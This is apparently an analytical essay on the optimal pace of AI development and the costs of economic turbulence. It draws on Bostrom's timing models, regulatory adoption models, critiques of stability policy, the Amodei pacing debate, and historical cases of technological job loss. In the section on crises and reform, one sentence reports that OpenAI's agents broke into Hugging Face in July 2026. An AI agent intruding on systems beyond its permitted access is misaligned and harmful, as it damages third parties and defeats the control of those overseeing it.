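Short waits usually make sense when research progresses very slowly, because waiting achieves little, or very quickly, because the risk soon becomes low. Long waits make sense only when the initial risk is high.

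Bostrom then considers how people value future years. If they care less about the distant future, centuries of extra life count for less, so they should wait longer. But if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer, impatience can be a reason to hurry. People may also value the first extra decades of life more than later ones. For example, few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately. Allowing for this makes the recommended waits somewhat longer.

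The most important change concerns when to wait, because Bostrom expects safety research to speed up greatly once researchers can study the actual system they are worried about. He assumes very rapid progress for weeks or months, then fairly fast progress for about a year, and much slower progress after that. In many cases the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". When he adds safety tests, the best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, with no fixed date.

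None of this includes the ordinary harms of turbulence, but on the same numbers they would matter little. If superintelligence were certain to be safe, each year of delay would reduce the average person's life expectancy by about 34 years. Ten years of turmoil that made everyone's life half as good would be equivalent to losing five years of life, so avoiding it would justify a delay of less than two months.

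This argument depends almost entirely on AI defeating ageing. If success meant 60 more years of life instead of 1,400, each year of delay would mean losing only half a year of life, and avoiding the same decade of turmoil could justify waiting about ten years. People who doubt that AI will soon let them live for centuries therefore have much less reason to accept turbulence for the sake of speed.

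Turbulence can also be a reason to hurry. Bostrom thinks systems just short of superintelligence might spread biological weapons, destabilise politics or provoke a major war. If those dangers last until more capable AI helps to control them, a pause exposes people to them for longer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the same trade-off for an AI lab. Advancing brings new dangers, while pausing prevents those but leaves the lab exposed to dangers from its existing systems. Waiting another month makes sense only if what the lab learns reduces future danger by more than the month adds.

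The moral assumptions are controversial. Olle Haggstrom, who is 58 and worries that AI may kill him before he is 65, responds in *Full speed ahead* that arguing for faster AI development in present circumstances is abhorrent. In the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, a critic objects that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. The critic also expects people to quote it as a general argument for acceleration. The reply is that ethics may be complicated enough to examine one part at a time, and that the interests of existing people are one part.

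The largest omission from Bostrom's 2026 paper is future generations, which he leaves for another time. He argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made human extinction less likely, because so many people might live later.

### Bostrom's two positions

Bostrom also co-wrote the proposal that governments should limit turbulence, and the two papers are mostly consistent. The earlier paper called for AI to arrive soon enough to help existing people, and supported limiting turbulence only if other things were equal. It also noted that people who care little about distant years of life might prefer to delay superintelligence until they were close to death, since its arrival could be dangerous. The 2026 paper quantifies one side of a conflict that the earlier paper left open.

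The papers differ more in what they take into account. The earlier one looked for advice that people with many different values could accept, whereas the later one considers a single moral view and says this view does not support any particular policy by itself. The later paper also assumes a single decision-maker can set the launch date, and warns that real attempts to delay AI could go wrong. For example, if computers and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI might leap ahead when the pause ended, causing more turbulence than steady progress would.

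The goals of faster AI progress and less turbulence conflict over particular policies. Bostrom points out that taxes on data centres, and laws that make it harder to lay off workers, would probably slow AI progress slightly even if legislators passed them for other reasons. By his estimates, even a small delay would do great harm. Wage insurance or a better unemployment system would avoid this problem. A pause between building a system and releasing it might also avoid it. The pause could give a parliament time to pass a law, but a year or two would not be enough to retrain millions of workers.

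### What people could learn by waiting

All these calculations would change if waiting revealed whether AI was harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each industry can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may cause a disaster, and some industries that have adopted it could not then switch back. Nobody knows at first whether it will, but each year without a disaster makes one less likely.

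An industry should switch to the new technology when the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it in a disaster. Industries where the technology could do little damage should therefore go first, and others should follow as confidence in it grows. Acemoglu and Lensman give an example with a 20 percent chance that the technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years to appear on average, half the industries using the technology are stuck with it, and the damage is one to five times what they produce. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year and the old one by 2 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years.

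If the new technology grows by 3.8 percent a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption is slower even though the technology is better, partly because the model assumes that more capable technology does more damage. An industry stuck with a harmful technology would suffer losses that grew by 3.8 percent a year instead of 2.6.

The other reason is that waiting gives up a smaller share of the total benefit when the technology grows faster. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future at 4 percent a year. If the technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, its first year accounts for about 1.4 percent of its total value. If it grows by 3.8 percent, more of the value comes later, and the first year accounts for only 0.2 percent. A short delay then gives up very little and may prevent a permanent loss.

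The result that industries should adopt a faster-growing technology more slowly holds only after a certain point. By the paper's formula, the first industries should adopt the faster technology after about nine years and the slower one after about 18. Adoption of the faster technology falls behind from about year 22, when only 7 percent of industries should be using the technology in either case. If the harm is always smaller than the technology's benefits, the result reverses and industries should adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

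This result differs from the earlier calculation, in which delay caused larger losses when growth was faster, because the technology in this model keeps improving while people wait. An industry that adopts it five years late gets the version it would have had by then anyway, so it loses only five years of use. In the earlier calculation, development stopped too, so people stayed permanently behind. Delaying the use of AI therefore causes much smaller losses than delaying its development, as long as companies keep developing products that they can't yet sell widely.

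The model also requires a discount rate higher than the growth rate, because otherwise the technology's total value would be infinite. At a 4 percent discount rate, it can't describe an economy that grows by 10 percent a year indefinitely. Its evidence for slow adoption therefore comes from much less dramatic technology than Bostrom has in mind.

Without regulation, firms would adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. The wrong firms may also adopt it first. For example, a social media company could profit from AI that spread disinformation and harmed democracy. A uniform tax would slow adoption by all firms but might not change which ones go first. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting low-risk industries use the technology freely while riskier ones wait until a set date.

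### Learning by using AI

In that model, people learn about the danger over time, no matter how little they use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) considers what happens if they can learn only by using it.

Suppose AI brings benefits worth $100 million a year, with a 60 percent chance that it also does $200 million of damage a year. The expected result is a loss of $20 million a year, so a cautious regulator would forbid it. But if one year of full use would reveal whether AI was harmful, and the regulator could then withdraw it, the regulator should allow AI despite the expected loss in the first year. There is a 40 percent chance that AI is safe and brings another $100 million in the second year. If the regulator counts that year at 90 percent of its value, this chance is worth $36 million, which is more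 than the $20 million expected loss.

If the regulator can't withdraw AI, the same trial loses an expected $20 million in the first year and $18 million in the second, so it should not go ahead. Irreversibility can also make an optimist more careful. With only a 40 percent chance of harm and nothing to learn from use, AI would be worth adopting everywhere immediately. But if use reveals harm and adoption is permanent, the best choice in this example is to start with about 78 percent of possible uses.

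Speed is attractive in Gans's model partly because he assumes that a full-scale trial gives a definite answer. His practical advice in *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024) is more cautious. He calls for more small experiments that can reveal harm while it is still possible to limit it. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also see trials as useful. A regulator first decides whether to allow immediate release or require a controlled test. If it requires a test, it uses the results to decide whether to release or withdraw the system. A tax would not work as well, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't see what each one believes.

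People probably learn about a technology's dangers both by using it more and as time passes. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, study this case for a technology that nobody can withdraw. They recommend limiting how far firms can expand its use in each period, with the regulator raising or holding the limit depending on the evidence. Firms may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others, so if even they stay below the limit, they probably have good reason to be careful, and the regulator doesn't need to push them to expand faster.

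Such a limit could still be very high. It follows the path that a regulator in control of the technology would choose, so a regulator who expected great benefits and little danger would allow fast growth. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that a slower expansion could also give governments time to build institutions and researchers time to find ways to prevent harm, which would strengthen the case for a low limit.

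### Lost jobs and damaged institutions

Job loss fits Gans's account of learning quite well. A laboratory can test whether software can prepare a tax return, but not whether accounting firms will respond by cutting staff or taking on more clients. Economic Policy's *AI harms and adoption* gives worker replacement as an example of a harm that is hard to assess without real-world use.

Small trials would miss some of the most serious effects, though. If one town's accountants lost their jobs, most could look for work elsewhere, so the trial might seem to go well. A queue for retraining would form only when accountants everywhere lost their jobs. Governments could learn more by first letting AI spread through one region or industry large enough for these effects to appear.

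Job loss is also only partly reversible. Firms can hire again, but in Levy Yeyati's model, faster adoption drives many more displaced workers out of the workforce permanently. This weakens the case for using fast adoption as an experiment. With good cushioning, fewer people suffer lasting harm if the experiment goes badly. Gans finds that spending on such protection can also reduce the need to learn through rapid adoption.

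Damage to institutions is closer to the case Acemoglu and Lensman describe, in which schools may be unable to remove language models even after discovering that they harm learning. A benefits agency that has dismissed its assessors might also be unable to stop using AI, and a government that used AI surveillance to weaken its opponents would not want to stop. The harm may also take years to appear. A country might need several elections to find out whether AI advisers had made ministers less responsive to voters.

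But people would learn little about these dangers by waiting without using AI. Parliaments can't observe how AI affects elections if nobody uses it in them. The best approach may be to allow limited use for long enough to see the effects, while keeping the old arrangements working. For example, an agency could use AI for a tenth of its claims over five years and keep enough human assessors to take over again. This would be slower than most companies would like, but it would apply only to uses that would be hard to reverse.

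### If the economy absorbs AI slowly

Supporters of slowing down also reply that delay may do little economic harm, because economies take years to make use of new technology. People have to change how they work, firms have to reorganise, and contracts have to expire. If firms need a decade to make full use of today's models, releasing better ones next year may add little to output. Pausing frontier development would let the rest of the economy catch up.

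Slow adoption can be a sensible response to fast progress. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models a firm deciding when to commit to an AI system that would be expensive to replace. Rapid improvement makes AI more valuable but can make it unwise to commit to today's version. An insurer might run a small trial this year but postpone rebuilding its claims department, because next year's models may need a different design. Some firms could therefore invest sooner if frontier progress slowed.

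But firms can skip versions. Suppose a hospital replaces its software every five years, and AI gets 10 percent better each year. If developers stop for a year, the hospital still buys on schedule, but its new system is 9 percent worse than it would have been, and the hospital keeps it for five years. The delay would make no difference only if something other than quality, such as staff training, limited what the hospital could do with the software. Some important uses also require little change in how organizations work. A small research team could use a better model to look for new drugs as soon as it was available, even if most offices never changed.

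Slow adoption also weakens the case for a pause. If accounting firms take ten years to adopt a new model, their staff have ten years to adjust, and holding back the model prevents little displacement. Delaying new models prevents a lot of turbulence while giving up few benefits only if AI disrupts people's lives before it becomes useful to them. That could happen if employers stopped hiring trainees because they expected better models, or if students dropped courses leading to jobs that would have lasted another decade. It could also happen if criminals adopted new models within days while banks took years to improve their defences.

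## The view that stability is the wrong aim for government

People who put speed first would accept a calmer transition if it caused no delay. Other critics would still object, because although they agree that upheaval hurts people, they think governments that pursue stability tend to protect those who already have wealth or power, sometimes by force.

### Who gains when ranks change

Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two ways in which AI could redistribute wealth and power. Concentration means that wealth and power become more unequal, with one person or country owning everything in the extreme case. Permutation means that they change hands, so that present rank no longer predicts future rank. Either can happen without the other. The richest tenth of a country could double its share of income while everyone kept their rank, which would be concentration without permutation. If the richest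 and poorest families instead swapped houses and bank accounts, their ranks would change but inequality would stay the same.

The aim they call continuity includes keeping both from being "unnecessarily large". One reason they give is that a person "expects to be among the losers", but someone at the bottom may expect to be among the winners.

In a footnote they imagine putting everybody's name in an urn. Each person draws a ticket and takes the position of the person named on it. Suppose five people have incomes of $10,000, $20,000, $30,000, $40,000 and $400,000. The average is $100,000, so the draw raises the expected income of four of the five, but most of that gain comes from a one-in-five chance of the top place. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income, the draw is only as good as a guaranteed income of about $39,500. The three poorest people would still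 take it, and the fourth would narrowly refuse.

Bostrom and colleagues add that this ignores the damage from the disruption itself. They also point out that people who unselfishly want to help the poor usually want a smaller gap between rich and poor, rather than a few poor people swapping places with the rich. Sharing the $500,000 equally would give everyone $100,000 without a gamble.

Real upheavals are also much less random than draws from an urn. Communist China took land and businesses from its old elite, and during the Cultural Revolution it shut the schools and universities their children might have attended. Yet *Persistence Through Revolutions* (Alesina et al., 2020) found that the grandchildren of that elite earn 16 percent more than other people.

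Bostrom and colleagues give the critics more support when they suggest that ranks could become harder to change after the transition, because parents can leave their children shares more easily than talent, and owners who live for centuries can keep what they have. A calm transition could therefore preserve today's ranking for a very long time.

This is a good reason to stop treating changes in which families are rich or which firms lead as harmful in themselves. But a government can prevent hardship without preventing those changes. Wage insurance, for example, protects a laid-off clerk's income without protecting her employer's market share.

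### Interest groups in long-stable societies

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982) that long stability slowly damages an economy. Groups that lobby for privileges take time to organise, so they accumulate in countries that avoid upheaval. Suppose the members of a trade association earn 1 percent of national income and can get a rule that brings them $100 million but costs the country $1 billion. They bear only about $10 million of the cost, so lobbying pays. If they earned half of national income, they would bear about $500 million and would oppose the rule. Olson used this reasoning to explain why Sweden grew well after 1945 without any upheaval. Practically all of its unionised manual workers belonged to one organisation, according to Econlib's biography of him.

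Olson also expected interest groups to slow the adoption of new technology. American dockworkers, who can close the ports from Maine to Texas, struck for three days in October 2024 and won a contract that keeps fully automated equipment out. Call-centre workers have no such power. A government that promised to limit disruption might therefore end up protecting the groups best able to resist it.

Olson's main evidence was the rapid growth of West Germany and Japan after the war had destroyed many of their interest groups. He also compared American states, counting each one's age from statehood or, in the former Confederacy, from the end of the Civil War. Older states had more union members and slower growth. Heckelman's *Explaining the rain* surveyed 25 years of later tests and found broad though not universal support, but only a handful of the tests checked directly whether stable societies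 accumulate more lobbies. Both the countries ruined by war and the poorer southern states had more catching up to do, so they might have grown quickly anyway.

Even if Olson was right, his theory isn't an argument for turbulence. It predicts the fastest growth where an upheaval is recent and people expect lasting stability, because constant instability gives lobbies new opportunities. He expected defeated countries to grow quickly only once they had "a free and stable legal order". In a 1963 article, *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, he argued that fast growth can destabilise a society by creating both many losers and a group of newly rich people who don't fit the old order.

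His theory does count against protection with no end date, and so does history. Acemoglu and Robinson describe in *Why Nations Fail* (2012) how Francis I of Austria banned new factories in Vienna in 1802 and later resisted railways, because he feared they would help revolution spread. If hospitals today had to delay any diagnostic software that doctors found disruptive, doctors would have a reason to call all of it disruptive. A rule that lapses after five years at least forces the people it protects to argue for it again.

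### Stability maintenance in China

A government can also keep order by silencing the people whom change has hurt. China's Communist Party has made "stability maintenance", or *weiwen*, a priority since it crushed the 1989 protests, and set it as a target for local officials. Under a "one-vote veto", an official could lose a promotion, whatever else she had achieved, if there was a large protest or too many residents took their complaints to Beijing. Some local governments hired men to intercept these petitioners and hold them in unofficial jails. In 2011 China budgeted more for public security, including ordinary policing and courts, than for defence (624 billion yuan compared with 601 billion).

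None of this spared people economic turbulence. From the late 1990s, state firms laid off well over 20 million workers in about five years. Many received a small allowance. But when laid-off workers in the city of Liaoyang protested in 2002 over unpaid wages and corruption, a court sent two of their leaders to prison.

The policy may not even have made China more stable. In *The Power of Instability* (2013), Lee and Zhang describe local officials who paid protesters to go home, which taught other people that they had to protest to get paid. Sociologists at Tsinghua University in Beijing concluded in 2010 that officials were creating instability by treating every complaint as a threat. They recommended giving people legal ways to press their interests.

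Defenders of non-turbulence can reply that turbulence is the loss people suffer when they can't adjust in time, and that a protest is only a symptom of it. Bostrom and colleagues want political systems to "adapt successfully to change" as well as keep order, and a state that jails people for reporting hardship will adapt badly.

That is a fair answer about what the goal means, but officials may still misuse it. Protests are easier to count than successful adaptation, so officials ordered to minimise turbulence will be tempted to minimise protests. The Chinese record is a strong reason not to make stability a target for officials. It is a much weaker objection to treating turbulence as one consideration among several in a country where courts, newspapers and unions can challenge the government's response.

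### Emergency powers on a world scale

Conditional stabilization could require powers that no government has ever had. Bostrom and colleagues intend it for cases where countries would otherwise fail to cooperate and catastrophe would follow, perhaps because anyone could cheaply build a device that would destroy humanity. Preventing the catastrophe might require watching the whole world intensively, suppressing dangerous knowledge or establishing a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

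Somebody also has to judge whether the situation is that bad. Suppose such a danger arises in one year out of a hundred. The authority recognises it 95 percent of the time, but also raises a false alarm in 5 percent of safe years. It would then declare about 59 emergencies in a thousand years, about 50 of them false. If nobody could withdraw the emergency powers afterwards, people would have a 95 percent chance of living under them within 50 years.

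Surveillance measures meant to prevent catastrophe could be very hard to withdraw. Bostrom and colleagues themselves expect automated surveillance to help regimes survive without the support of the public or wider elites, letting them take more of the country's output and control citizens more closely. Such measures could therefore cause extreme concentration of power.

A defender of conditional stabilization would say that human extinction is worse than a false alarm or even a long dictatorship. That may be true, but the risk of extinction can't justify worldwide surveillance to prevent a wave of unemployment, however painful. Anyone who wants to limit ordinary turbulence can still reject conditional stabilization entirely.

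Smaller emergency powers need limits too. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that everyone should keep a decent degree of control over their own life, for example through inalienable rights. Expiry dates also help, but only to a degree. France declared a state of emergency after the Paris attacks of November 2015, and parliament extended it six times. By the time it ended in 2017, a new statute had moved several of its powers into ordinary law. Still, the deadlines made legislators vote in public on each extension.

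### Crises that open the way to reform

Upheaval sometimes brings reforms that decades of calm politics could not. Britain gave the vote to most women over 30 in 1918 and founded the National Health Service in 1948. In *The Great Leveler* (2017), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that only mass warfare, revolution, state collapse and plague have ever reduced inequality on a large scale. He reports that the richest 1 percent of Japanese received 19.9 percent of income in 1938 and 6.4 percent in 1945. Land reform under the American occupation then cut the share of farmland worked by tenants from nearly half to about a tenth. If Scheidel is right, a government that keeps the AI transition calm may also preserve inequalities that a crisis would have reduced.

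But the Second World War killed more than 60 million people, and nobody can choose the reforms that come from such upheaval without its other effects. Upheaval between the wars also helped dictators. The Nazi party won 2.6 percent of the German vote in 1928 and 37 percent in July 1932, after the Depression had put millions out of work. Japan's land reform depended on an occupying army with a plan and on landlords too weak to resist.

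Large reforms have also passed without a catastrophe. Britain introduced old-age pensions in 1908, and the United States created Medicare in 1965, during a boom. Both lasted, though neither levelled incomes nearly as much as Scheidel has in mind.

Shocks can start a debate without settling it, as a small AI crisis has already shown. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave the attack as one of two reasons he had come to favour slowing AI development. On 29 September, just over two weeks after his essay appeared, the leading companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. But VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, found that there were still no new laws eleven weeks after the essay.

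The possibility of reform is therefore a poor reason to allow turbulence, but reformers should have bills ready in case turbulence comes anyway. They should also watch how governments use payments to restore calm. Payments just large enough to end the protests may leave displaced workers with no more power than before and give legislators less reason to act.

### Small shocks and large ones

The economist Hyman Minsky argued that calm makes financial systems dangerous. After a crash, banks lend mainly to firms that can pay both the interest and the loan out of their income. As good years pass, banks start lending to firms that can pay only the interest and must keep renewing the loan. Eventually they lend to firms that can't pay even the interest unless the property they bought rises in price. A firm with $100 million of buildings and $70 million of debt can survive a 20 percent fall in property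 prices. If it borrows $90 million instead because the past ten years were quiet, the same fall leaves it owing more than its buildings are worth.

This view has some historical support. In *Learning from History* (2018), Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer studied 60 countries over about two centuries. They found that long periods of unusually low volatility in share prices led people to borrow more, which made banking crises more likely.

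Nassim Taleb, a former options trader, applies a similar idea to politics. He and the political scientist Mark Blyth argued in 2011 that the Arab dictatorships had looked stable because they suppressed every small disturbance, and that this made their eventual collapse worse. Taleb compares this to fighting forest fires. If rangers put out every small fire, dead wood builds up until one starts that nobody can control.

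AI policy could make the same mistake. The country in the earlier example, which can retrain and place 200,000 people a year, might ban firms from automating two million jobs for five years and do nothing else to prepare. When the ban ended, all two million people would lose their jobs at once and wait an average of five years for a new one. Without the ban, if the same jobs had disappeared evenly over those five years, the average wait would have been half as long.

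A gradual schedule avoids this by letting some of the change through every year. Minsky and Taleb therefore give good reasons not to hold change back and then release it all at once, but little reason to oppose gradualism.

Their argument also fits some shocks better than others. A small fire burns up fuel, and a minor software failure may lead a bank to fix a weakness before criminals exploit it. But a bookkeeper who loses her job and never works again does not make other bookkeepers safer. Taleb accepts that a system can gain strength at the expense of its parts, as when restaurants in general improve because individual ones fail. A government could let firms fail and still support the people who worked in them. Minsky himself wanted a great deal of stabilisation, including large government deficits in a slump, emergency lending by the central bank and a public job for anyone willing to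 work.

### Who decides how much is too much

There is no agreed measure of "excessive" turbulence, so whoever sets the limit has a lot of power. The same problem arises in the dispute over Amodei's call for AI companies to slow down and have outside evaluators work inside each company, although that dispute is more about safety than jobs.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that an unregulated race will lead to the worst outcomes and thinks Amodei is sincere. But he objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because the government makes them. He predicts that evaluators who sit beside Anthropic's engineers and earn a fifth as much will eventually apply for jobs there,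 and he expects them to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026, attacks Amodei from the opposite side. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) explains Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture", which is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. Sacks repeated the charge to VandeHei and Allen's readers in November, adding that the rules impose "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". If a safety audit cost $20 million a year, it would equal 0.03 percent of revenue for a company taking in $65 billion, as Anthropic was on course to do in August, but twice the revenue of a start-up taking in $10 million.

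Sacks told companies to go ahead and slow down by themselves, but without an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" or an approval process that replaces product liability (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

Amodei has answered some of this criticism. He told critics in August that many of the rules Anthropic supports exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which he published in November, outlines a law to govern the frontier companies. This partly meets Karpf's demand for government force. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports Amodei's view that obeying such a law should not protect companies from liability, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

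Exemptions help small firms only while they stay small. A start-up catching up with Anthropic would cross the threshold just as it became a serious rival, so the rules could still protect the leading companies from the competitors they fear most. Kahn replies to Sacks that San Francisco regulates its restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. But competing with the leading AI companies takes billions of dollars' worth of computers, so AI may have far fewer competitors to lose than the restaurant business does.

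Karpf and Sacks disagree about who should be in charge instead. Karpf wants agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to be more aggressive, while Sacks relies on liability and market pressure. Liability may suit dangerous products, but it does little to limit turbulence. A clerk normally can't sue a software company for making a product good enough to replace her. In *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) proposes a compromise modelled on finance, in which companies write binding rules under government oversight. Karpf's worry about industry shaping its own regulation would apply to this too.

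Neither critic shows that limiting turbulence is a bad goal, but they do show that AI companies should not decide how much turbulence is acceptable. A legislature could set the limit in terms people can check, such as how long displaced workers wait for a new job, and have it expire unless a later vote renews it. Legislators will sometimes set the limit badly or to please their donors. Voters can then remove them, but this helps only if the next election comes before the damage is permanent.

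## What earlier rapid changes show about the harm done by speed

The case for or against slowing AI depends on how much harm speed does by itself. The ideal evidence would be two similar places going through the same change, one over five years and the other over twenty. There are almost no such comparisons in history, because fast changes have usually also been large, or have hit a few places much harder than the rest.

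### Enclosure in Tudor England

From the late fifteenth century, English landlords fenced off common land and turned ploughed fields into sheep pasture. Wool paid well, and one shepherd could replace many ploughmen. Families lost grazing rights, work and sometimes their houses. The Crown resisted with laws and inquiries from the 1490s to the 1640s. In *The Great Transformation* (1944), Karl Polanyi argued that England escaped grave damage only because this resistance slowed enclosure to a pace people could bear. He thought the harm depended on whether people found new livelihoods as fast as they lost old ones.

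Earlier historians had called the laws against enclosure useless. James Gairdner, for example, thought their frequent repetition proved that they did not work. Polanyi replied that a law can fail to stop a change and still usefully delay it. His logic is right, but he also concedes that the laws never seem to have stopped enclosure, "nor even to have obstructed it seriously". Landlords packed juries with their own servants, and a lord could sometimes escape a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across his pasture. Laws this weak seem unlikely to have saved the country, and Polanyi gives no figures for how fast enclosure went with or without them.

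Edwin Gay estimated in 1903, from the Crown's own inquiries, that landlords enclosed less than 3 percent of the land in 24 counties between 1455 and 1607. J. R. Wordie's *The Chronology of English Enclosure* (1983) estimates that 45 percent of England was already enclosed by 1500, and that another 2 percent was enclosed in the sixteenth century and 24 percent in the seventeenth. By Wordie's estimates, enclosure was slowest in the century when the Crown opposed it most consistently, as Polanyi's argument would predict. But a growing population was also making grain more valuable compared with wool, which gave landlords less reason to switch to sheep. And the much faster enclosure of the seventeenth century, often by agreement among landholders, did not bring a disaster on the scale Polanyi feared. He was right to ask whether slowing enclosure prevented great harm, but the Tudor evidence isn't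 enough to tell.

### Wages and riots in industrial Britain

Industrialisation was a bigger change, and for several decades most workers gained little from it. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) found that British real wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century while output per worker grew. His earlier paper, *Capital Accumulation, Technological Change, and the Distribution of Income*, reports that output per worker rose by 37 percent and the profit rate doubled between 1800 and 1840. Wages began to keep up with productivity only after the middle of the century, too late to help people who had started work in 1800.

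Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, disputes that owners took a growing share of income. He agrees that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output per worker. But wages kept pace with productivity when he measured them against the price of what workers made, and labour's share of national income changed little. Suppose the price of cloth halves while a weaver's wage and the price of bread stay the same. Her wage is now worth twice as much cloth, but it buys no more bread. On this account, workers did badly mainly because the goods they bought didn't get cheaper as fast as the goods they made.

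Whoever is right, the pause is some evidence against the claim that speed causes the harm. A 37 percent rise over 40 years is growth of 0.8 percent a year, which is slow by modern standards. In Allen's model, wages recovered once owners had reinvested enough profit to supply the capital that the new technology required. A policy that slowed investment could have prolonged the pause.

Some workers lost much more than a pay rise. Farm labourers earned up to half of their winter income by threshing grain by hand, and a horse-powered threshing machine did the work of about five of them. In 1830 labourers across England began burning barns and smashing machines in the Captain Swing riots, named after the made-up signature on their threatening letters. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to trace the spread of the machines across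 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1 percent of the parishes known to have machines and 13.6 percent of the others.

Farmers with machines might have had angrier labourers for some other reason, so Caprettini and Voth used soil type to test whether the machines caused the riots. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which farmers grew less often on heavy clay, and clay parishes had been no calmer than others before 1830. Using this method, they estimated that each machine led to more than six extra riots, compared with about 0.4 in the simple comparison. The evidence that machines caused riots is stronger than the evidence for how many they caused. The number is very uncertain because so few of the machines appear in the advertisements. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had an advertisement for one.

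Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786, 44 years before the riots of 1830, and it had been spreading more quickly since 1810. Caprettini and Voth blame the riots on "rapid, regionally concentrated job losses", but they compare places with and without machines, rather than places where machines arrived quickly with places where they arrived slowly. They also find that machines had about a third as much effect on rioting in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. This result, which they regard as tentative, suggests that access to other work mattered at least as much as time to adjust.

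The 2017 working paper version of the same study reported that areas with riots adopted technology and took out patents more slowly for decades afterwards. The published version omits this finding, so it should be treated with caution. If it is right, rapid change that provokes violence can slow later technological progress, which matters to anyone who wants AI to advance quickly.

### What sudden job loss does to pay and health

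Modern payroll records let researchers measure much better what happens to individuals. In *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (1993), Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan compared Pennsylvania workers who left firms during mass layoffs in the early 1980s with similar workers who kept their jobs. All had spent at least six years with one employer. Six years later, the workers who had lost their jobs still earned about 25 percent less than they otherwise would have.

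Some laid-off workers also died sooner. Sullivan and Till von Wachter linked Pennsylvania's payroll records to death records in *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009). Among men with long service, death rates in the year after a layoff were 50 to 100 percent higher than expected. At that increase, a normal rate of 3 deaths per thousand would rise to between 4.5 and 6. Twenty years later their death rates were still 10 to 15 percent higher. If the increase lasted for life, a man laid off at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy.

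Pennsylvania was losing its steel industry at the time, so these losses may be unusually large. But Marcus Eliason and Donald Storrie found in *Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (2009) that men who lost their jobs when Swedish workplaces closed in 1987 and 1988 were 44 percent more likely to die over the next four years than similar men who did not. They found no such effect for women. The men's risk rose even though Sweden had generous benefits and only about 2 percent of its workforce was unemployed when the closures began.

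All three studies measure the harm of losing a job, and a slower transition might only postpone that harm. To judge the effect of speed, we need to know whether losing a job does more damage when many other people lose theirs at the same time. Steven Davis and von Wachter come close to testing this in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (2011), which uses American social security records from 1974 to 2008 to study men who had been with a large employer for at least three years. Those who lost their jobs in mass layoffs eventually lost earnings worth 1.4 years of their old pay if national unemployment was below 6 percent at the time, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

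Levy Yeyati's retraining queue would produce this pattern, but employers also hire less in a recession because customers are spending less. If AI displaced people during a boom, the queue might be just as long, but new vacancies would appear faster. The doubling is therefore better evidence about crowded job markets than about rapid technological change.

### Telephone operators

In 1920, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Over the next two decades, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches across more than half of the country's network. In most smaller cities, nearly every subscriber switched to dialling at the same moment. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied about 2,800 cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which switched before 1940. When a city switched, the number of young operators there immediately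 fell by 50 to 80 percent, which eliminated nearly 2 percent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women.

Feigenbaum and Gross linked women's census records ten years apart, using family trees to follow those who changed their names when they married. They compared operators with similar working women nearby, in cities that switched and cities that did not. In cities that switched between the two censuses, operators aged 26 or over were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all by the second census. Operators of any age who still had jobs were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paid occupation.

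Young women who reached working age after the switch did much better. In the cities that had switched, they were as likely to have jobs as young women elsewhere. More of them became typists and secretaries, often in industries that had not employed any before, and others went into lower-paid work such as serving food. The estimate is too imprecise to show that new jobs replaced every lost one. It rules out a loss as large as the fall in operators' jobs only at a little above the 10 percent significance level, a weaker standard than economists usually require.

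This is encouraging evidence about small, sudden changes. A city could absorb the overnight loss of 2 percent of young women's jobs, but AT&T took decades to automate its exchanges across the country, so most cities did not face the shock at the same time. Adjustment also seems to have been worse where other demand for labor was weak, as in the Depression. Feigenbaum and Gross think that workers with the least time to adjust, and the most invested in the occupation, suffer most.

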